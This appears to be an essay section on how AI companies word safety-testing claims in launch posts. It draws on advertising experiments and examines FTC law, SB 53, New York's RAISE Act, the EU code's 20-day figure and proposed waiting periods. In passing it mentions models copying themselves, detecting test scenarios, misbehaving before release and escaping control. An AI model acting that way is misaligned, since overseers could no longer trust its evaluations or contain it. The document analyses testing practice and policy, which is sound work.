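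"Tested" is the plainest of these words and may mislead the most. It means that somebody carried out a test, but people usually mention a test because the product passed. Anthropic could truthfully have written that Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6, although Apollo drew no conclusion about whether the model was aligned. A model's name also covers many versions. "GPT-4 was tested for its ability to copy itself" is true, but the evaluators never had the version OpenAI released.

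A reader may also infer from "tested" that a bad result would have stopped the launch. That was true of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, but less true of GPT-4o, for which OpenAI had an earlier version ready.

| | What the company says | What a reasonable reader infers | What the company could deny having said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Testing was "extensive" or the "most rigorous" to date | Testers had weeks or months, and no less time than for earlier models | That testing lasted any particular time, or that it hadn't become shorter |
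| Scope | Experts "tested" or red teamed the model | They examined the version on sale, for the risks that matter most to its users | That they had the final version, or that they looked for a given risk |
| Independence | The testers were "external" or "third-party" | They chose their own tests and could publish whatever they found | That they chose the tests, went unpaid or could publish without approval |

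Numbers leave much less room for denial. Even OpenAI's "multiple weeks" for GPT-5.6 Sol means at least two.

### How much "red teaming" can cover

The term "red teaming" is also unclear. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six early exercises (tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference) and surveyed the research literature. It found no agreement on what red teaming should include, how to organise it or how to judge whether it had succeeded.

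Some organisations did a single round of red teaming, while others used the results of one round to plan the next. The red teamers could be specialists, members of the public or other language models. Members of the public worked within time limits and mostly tried attacks that succeeded easily, so they may not have tested more difficult risks. Specialists usually had fewer time limits. In half of the cases, the organisation published no examples of the harmful behaviour it had found. Organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on specialists.

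Feffer and colleagues accepted that red teaming can be useful and that companies may do more than they disclose. They objected to presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk, which they thought came close to "security theater". They proposed a list of questions for organisers, including which version of the model the team will attack, how many members come from outside, whether the exercise has a time limit and how long it took. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o answers only the question about outside members.

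Their cases are now old, but later work has not settled what "red teaming" means. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft staff describe it as imitating real attacks on complete systems, and acknowledge that many questions about how to do it remain open. By that definition, the testers who used GPT-4o's voice mode through the iPhone app were clearly red teaming, while those who sent single prompts to an early checkpoint may not have been. OpenAI counts both as red teaming, along with automated attacks. Human experts trying to break the finished product may therefore be only part of what a company calls red teaming.

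### Experiments with advertising claims

In 1977 Richard Harris, a psychologist at Kansas State University, published an experiment in which people heard a recording of 20 invented radio commercials, then marked written statements about the products as true, false or neither. They marked a statement as true 89% of the time when the commercial had made it directly, and about 80% of the time when the commercial had only implied it. Harris concluded that people process and remember the two kinds of claim in much the same way.

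Harris, in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, describes a typical later version of the experiment with 24 commercials, each in two forms. One form stated that taking Eradicold Pills as directed would get you through a winter without colds. The other told listeners to get through a winter without colds and to take Eradicold Pills as directed, but did not state a link between the two. Afterwards, listeners often could not tell whether a claim had been stated or implied. Launch posts sometimes similarly put a sentence about testing next to one announcing the release, and readers may assume that one led to the other.

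The 1977 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Harris asked listeners whether the statements were true, not whether the commercials had made them. The products were invented, so the commercials were the listeners' only source of information about them. A listener could realise that a commercial had only implied a claim and still mark it as true.

Harris, McCoy and colleagues (1987), in *An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength*, tested memory for the wording more directly. They had 103 students read a story containing 16 slogans, half of them direct ("cures the flu") and half implied ("fights the flu"). In a multiple-choice test, the students remembered 45% of the implied slogans as direct claims. They made the opposite mistake with 33% of the direct slogans, although Harris and colleagues wrote that it seldom occurred. The students strengthened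 claims more often than they weakened them, but only by about 11 percentage points. Many of the other errors were probably ordinary forgetting.

Another study, *Memory for auditorily and visually presented commericals* (Mady and Newman, 1987), found that participants could distinguish the two kinds of claim whether they heard or read the commercials. But they also tended to accept claims more readily after a second exposure, an effect that was statistically significant for the written commercials. If the same is true of claims about AI, a phrase may become more convincing as companies and news stories repeat it.

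Two experiments from 1978 tested wording closer to "extensive". Terence Shimp showed people a television commercial which said that a deodorant called Mennen E "goes on warmer and drier", without saying than what. About 60% thought the commercial claimed that Mennen E beat every other deodorant, and half of those thought it had said so directly. Morris Holbrook wrote two advertisements for an imaginary foreign car. One gave facts, such as 27 miles per gallon, and the other gave praise, such as "truly excellent gas mileage". For five of the car's six qualities, Holbrook found no significant difference in what the two groups of readers believed. This raises the possibility that "extensive" reassures people about as much as a real figure would, though a null result doesn't prove that the two versions worked equally well.

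Attentive readers may still be misled. *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims* (Johar, 1995) found that people who were more involved with an advertisement could be deceived by incomplete comparisons, because they filled in the missing part. Less involved people were deceived by claims with an inconspicuous qualification, because they missed it. OpenAI's phrase about o3 qualifies "most rigorous" with "our" and "to date". A hurried reader could easily miss these qualifications and remember only "most rigorous". An attentive reader would notice them, but might still assume that OpenAI's earlier programmes met a high standard.

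The experiment whose wording is closest to a testing claim gives a reason for caution. In *Clinically studied or clinically proven?*, Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) showed 316 adults an advertisement for a brain-health supplement. Depending on the version, it described the ingredients as "clinically studied", "clinically proven" or neither. "Studied" means only that somebody did a study, which may have found no benefit. Participants viewed the advertisement for a minute, spent a minute on another task, and then chose from a list the phrase they had seen.

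| Version shown | Remembered "proven" | Remembered "studied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Clinically proven" | 56% | 34% |
| "Clinically studied" | 49% | 39% |
| Neither phrase | 50% | 36% |

Almost half of the participants who had read "studied" remembered "proven", but so did half of those who had read neither word, so "studied" doesn't seem to have caused the mistake. Only 26% of all participants chose the right answer, when guessing would have produced 20%. People apparently expect this kind of advertisement to claim proof, and they fall back on that expectation when they forget the wording. Many people may similarly assume that a large company tests its AI models thoroughly, whatever it writes in a launch post. More precise wording might not correct that assumption unless readers notice and remember it.

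All of this research used consumer products, and many of the participants were students. In a 1971 study, Ivan Preston and a colleague rewrote advertisements as news stories, letters and memos, and found that people were less likely to accept the implied claims as part of the message. A launch post is partly an advertisement and partly a technical announcement, so its readers could also be less likely to accept implied claims than readers of an ordinary advertisement.

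None of these experiments included a claim about AI safety, so the table's inferences about duration, scope and independence are based on argument rather than measurement. Researchers could measure them fairly easily by showing one group OpenAI's sentence about o3 and another group a version with dates, then asking both how long they think the testing lasted and who could have stopped the launch.

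### The case for short claims

Companies can reasonably defend leaving testing details out of a launch post, which is short and mainly tells people what a product does. Grice's rule is to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and most people who want to try a new chatbot don't need a testing schedule. Those who do can follow a link to the system card. A number without explanation can also mislead. If OpenAI had put METR's 15 days in the o3 launch post, many readers would have thought all the testing took 15 days.

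People also discount praise. In a 1980 study by Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll, 100 participants read five advertisements full of vague praise. On average, 44% thought the advertisements conveyed specific factual claims that a reader might infer from the praise, but only 11% believed those claims. Specialists in AI safety are probably even more sceptical, and they know what to check in the system card.

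The weakest argument for leaving out the length of testing is that announcements need to be short, because "for 15 days" is shorter than "with our most rigorous safety program to date". A link to the system card helps only if the card has been published and says how long testing took. GPT-4o's card came out months after the model launched, and most of the cards don't give the length of the whole testing period.

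Scepticism is hard to teach with a general warning. Harris found that written instructions about unwarranted inferences made no difference to how people remembered commercials. A training session helped only when participants practised on examples and answered aloud. Having the text at hand also helps. *The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults* (1987) reports that younger adults were less easily misled than older ones when they could look at the advertisement while answering, though the two groups did equally badly from memory. A specialist with both the launch post and the system card open is therefore less likely to be misled by a phrase than someone who hears it second-hand.

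Discounting these phrases also hurts careful companies. If readers ignore the word "extensive", a company that gave outside testers two months gets no more credit than one that gave them four days. The more careful company can show the difference only by publishing details.

For o3, OpenAI could have done that in fewer than 60 words. The version below uses only facts from the system card OpenAI published on launch day. It leaves out reports that some testers had less than a week, because those reports come from anonymous sources.

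"We ran automated safety tests on o3 throughout training and on the final candidates. Five outside organisations assessed the model or its safeguards. One of them, METR, spent 15 days assessing earlier versions. We rated o3 below our 'High' risk level, but our models are close to that level for biology."

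## What law and published standards require of a testing claim

In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's launch, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, two of which concern testing. The companies promised to red team new models internally and externally for risks such as biological weapons, hacking, self-replication and bias, and to involve independent experts in every major public release. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

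The commitments set no minimum number of days, hours or testers, and no deadline for the reports. The companies also didn't promise to give testers the final version. OpenAI's spokesperson could therefore describe the testing of GPT-4o as consistent with the commitments, although the final evaluations took one week and the system card came out almost three months after the launch. The commitments cover only models more powerful than any already released. OpenAI might have argued that GPT-4o fell outside them, since METR found it no better than GPT-4 at agent tasks.

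More recent federal arrangements are also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House reviewed a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the framework lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. On that description, a company that submitted a model three days before launch would also be taking part. The government has not published the framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so outsiders can't easily check the details. In late September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism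 and police yourselves."

### Advertising law

Launch posts promote products, so ordinary advertising law probably covers them. The FTC's policy on deception (FTC, 1983) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a company can break the law with a literally true sentence.

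In a second policy, the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for every objective claim, stated or implied, before they publish it. The company must have at least the support that an advertisement says it has, as in "tests prove", and any further support that readers reasonably infer. If the advertisement doesn't indicate any level of support, the FTC decides what would be reasonable by weighing factors such as the cost of getting evidence, the harm a false claim could do and the amount of evidence that experts in the field expect.

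Companies can defend a claim as puffery, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it, such as "the world's best coffee". The defence works only for claims that nobody could prove false, and the phrases in launch posts vary widely in how easily they could be proved false.

OpenAI's claim of "70+ external experts" for GPT-4o is plainly objective, so OpenAI needed records showing that at least 70 outsiders had worked on the model by 13 May 2024. Anyone who joined the red teaming after that date doesn't count, because the support has to exist before the claim is made. The number is probably right, so a complaint would have a better chance against what the sentence implies. If reasonable readers took it to mean that 70 experts had examined the features on sale on 13 May, OpenAI would need support for that too, but the red teamers had concentrated on speech,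 which wasn't yet available.

"Rigorously tested" is harder to classify because it combines a fact, that somebody tested the model, with a judgement about how well they did it. A company that had done no testing couldn't defend the claim as opinion. If it had tested for four days, it could argue that "rigorously" is an opinion, and its critics would need a survey, which the FTC accepts for this purpose, or similar evidence that consumers understood something more definite.

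OpenAI's claim that o3 went through its "most rigorous safety program to date" is a comparison that could be false, which weakens the puffery defence. But the claim doesn't specify how rigour is measured, so OpenAI could cite the tests it had added since GPT-4o, while a critic could cite the shorter schedule. If OpenAI had made a sensible comparison before the launch, the FTC would probably struggle to prove deception. Anthropic took a bigger risk when it claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 had the most comprehensive safety evaluations "of any model", because it needed a reasonable basis for that claim on launch day and had no way to check the comparison.

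### A ruling on car seats

Makers of children's car seats also advertise safety testing that buyers can't inspect. Nuna, for example, wrote on its website that its products were "extensively tested", that its methods went beyond what the law required, and that it regularly used "accredited, independent labs". It later recalled more than 600,000 Rava seats because crumbs and dust could stop the harness from tightening properly. Eliana Ricardo Moncada, who had paid $399.99 for a Rava, sued under New York's consumer protection law, arguing that the safety claims had led her to overpay.

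Nuna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that its statements were puffery. Castel (2026), the federal judge in *Ricardo Moncada v. Nuna Baby Essentials, Inc*, agreed that reasonable buyers would recognise "premium", "expertly engineered" and "unwavering security" as opinion or exaggeration. But the judge found that buyers could plausibly read the statements about testing as factual claims that the seat had gone through thorough testing that exceeded legal standards, even though Nuna had named no particular regulation.

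Nuna had relied on an earlier case in which a court found a jeweller's claim to use only pearls that "meet the strictest standards" too vague to support a lawsuit. Castel thought a car seat was a very different context and that the court needed evidence about how buyers would understand the words. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Castel did not find that Nuna had lied or tested too little.

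Nuna's wording is close to "extensive external red teaming", and the ruling suggests that an American court might treat such a phrase as a statement of fact. But the comparison is imperfect because car seats have to meet federal safety standards, which give "above and beyond what's required" a definite meaning. No American law set a testing standard for AI models when OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3, so a judge might find "rigorous" closer to the pearls example.

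Another part of the ruling is more helpful to someone suing an AI company. Ricardo Moncada also complained that Nuna kept quiet about the harness. According to *safety claims aren't vague in context of child car seats*, by law professor Tushnet (2026), that argument failed because parents had already posted their complaints on Reddit and in a public government database. Under New York law, silence can be deceptive when only the business has the important information. The complaints about the Rava were public, but in May 2024 only OpenAI and people working with it knew that the final evaluations of GPT-4o had taken a week. A company that publishes its testing dates in a system card on launch day would have a much better defense against such a claim.

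Other judges have been more willing to accept the puffery defence. Less than three weeks after the Nuna ruling, a different federal court in New York dismissed a suit over a car seat advertised as meeting a "higher standard of safety", a phrase it considered too vague (Tushnet, 2026, *“higher standard of safety” is puffery even as to child car seats*). In a case against the carmaker FCA, the court held that even "rigorous testing" was puffery (Midpage, *Beck v. FCA US LLC*). But a 2021 case against Graco, another maker of car seats, went further than the Nuna ruling on the word "tested". The plaintiffs alleged that Graco had sold seats as "side-impact tested" although its own tests didn't show that they were safe in such crashes. Tushnet (2021, *“tested” can misleadingly imply high performance on test*) concluded from the case that the word can mislead buyers about the result. By that reasoning,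 Anthropic would have taken a legal risk if it had advertised Opus 4.6 as tested by Apollo Research without adding that Apollo had reached no conclusion.

It is therefore fairly safe for a company to describe its testing only with adjectives, and riskier to state who did the testing, what standard they used and what they found. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer "extensive" to a number, even though a number would help readers more. Private plaintiffs face a further difficulty when the product is free. Ricardo Moncada could claim an injury because she had paid for the seat, but someone who uses the free version of ChatGPT has not overpaid for anything.

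### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to AI developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

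The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, which limits the rule's reach. A single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A misleading claim about tests for racial bias, bad medical advice or emotional dependence would fall outside this rule, though advertising law might still cover it.

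Legislators weakened the rule before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they exempted statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That maximum applies to each violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest companies, which bad publicity would probably cost more than the fine.

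Opus 4.6 came out five weeks after the law took effect. If a prosecutor argued that the phrase "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any model" misled people about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, Anthropic could reply that its staff believed the claim. The exception also requires the belief to be reasonable, and Anthropic's more careful wording in the system card, published the same day, would make reasonableness harder to show. But the prosecutor would first have to prove that the exaggeration was material, which is doubtful because the card described the tests and their weaknesses at length.

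SB 53 may affect testing claims mainly through what it makes companies publish. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can no longer wait until months after the launch. The law doesn't require it to say how long any test lasted.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act similarly bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,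 a tenth of the original amounts (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Every frontier developer will have to publish a report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, intended uses and supported languages. Large developers face heightened requirements, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, where silence is the safest legal choice. It applies less to system cards, because large developers have to publish their risk assessments anyway. Readers would lose very little if the ban made companies drop "most rigorous" from their launch posts.

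### Complaints and investigations

An early complaint under SB 53 concerned safeguards rather than testing claims. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without protections that its own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied.

The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accused it of making unfounded safety claims, which is closer to the subject of launch posts. These are still allegations. To win on that point, the states would have to show that particular statements were factual claims and that they were false, which is roughly what Ricardo Moncada has to show.

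The FTC is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

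Neither report mentions launch posts. The inquiry may concern only the summer's security incidents or users' data, and a subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Outsiders may not learn more for some time, because the FTC wrote in its 1984 policy that it would rarely disclose unfinished inquiries into advertisers' evidence. But an agency that already has a company's records on safeguards could easily compare them with what the company told the public. Those records may include the dates missing from launch posts and system cards.

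### Europe's 20 business days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives its figure of at least 20 business days in an appendix on evaluation teams. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, has a similar figure, but only for substantially new systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of published access windows, includes both. Its author, miclchen, compiled it largely with an AI model and then spot-checked it. Readers can use the list to compare the code's figure with some tests done since the code came out.

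| Evaluator and model | Access or testing period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | From 10 July 2025, four weeks before launch | 20 at most |
| UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5 | Eight days from 13 November 2025 | 6 |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Two weeks in November 2025 | About 10 |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |

Only METR's work on GPT-5 could have reached 20 days, and METR delivered its preliminary results on the seventeenth day. Companies often don't publish how long outside testers had, so the list may not be typical. Short testing periods for outsiders don't prove that a company's own staff had too little time.

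Signatories to the code also agree to have independent outside evaluators test their models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do this work and some are already busy working inside the companies.

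Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs tells the European Commission that it will use the code to show that it meets its obligations under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Other companies must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The binding duties come from the Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

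The code calls 20 days appropriate for most evaluations, not all, so a signatory that gives its evaluators ten days has not automatically broken the law. The company can argue that a particular test needed less time, for instance because the evaluator was rerunning tests it had already built for a similar model. It owes that explanation to regulators rather than to the public.

### Proposals for a minimum period

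In late 2026, several people proposed fixed waiting periods, mostly for a company's own use of a model rather than for its public release. METR had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) for checking models earlier than launch, because employees can misuse an unreleased model, thieves can steal it, and the model itself can misbehave inside the company. A test in the last week before launch is too late to prevent these harms.

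Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a legal minimum testing period that would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from a checkpoint's exact contents, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the period ended. Because any change to the model would change the hash, the auditor could tell whether the version in use was the one that had completed the testing period. Nobody outside OpenAI could make that kind of check when the company called its checkpoints of o3 "basically identical" to the released model.

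The rule would apply to a family of models once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as when a company needed a new model to stop one that was already causing damage. Wang would let the company keep training during the wait. Blocking training as well would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

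Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed something similar as part of a possible law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) says that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and that Anthropic has committed to 14 days. Fourteen calendar days contain 10 working days, half the European figure, although the two periods restrict different things.

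Amodei's main purpose is to slow AI development, and extra time for testers is partly a side effect. Gould and Bostock doubt that the wait would slow development much. In the forecasting model they used, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are no longer than that because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If they are right, the small slowdown is a reason for people who mainly want more testing to support the wait.

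A company could also fill any fixed period with weak tests. Under a 60-day minimum, it could run its automated evaluations on the first day and do no testing for the other 59, or spend the two months repeating scenarios that the model detects as tests. Its launch post could then claim "60 days of safety testing", which would be technically true and sound more impressive than "rigorous". The minimum might also become the normal length, so that a company that would have tested for four months felt entitled to stop after two.

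These are good reasons not to treat a waiting period as proof of careful testing, but the wait would still make problems easier to investigate. When OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in a week, any problem that took ten days to investigate threatened the launch date. If the model had to wait 60 days anyway, testers who found something odd in the first week could follow it up without asking for a delay. For outside evaluators to benefit too, a law would have to give them access from the first day of the wait and let them publish how much of that time they were able to use.
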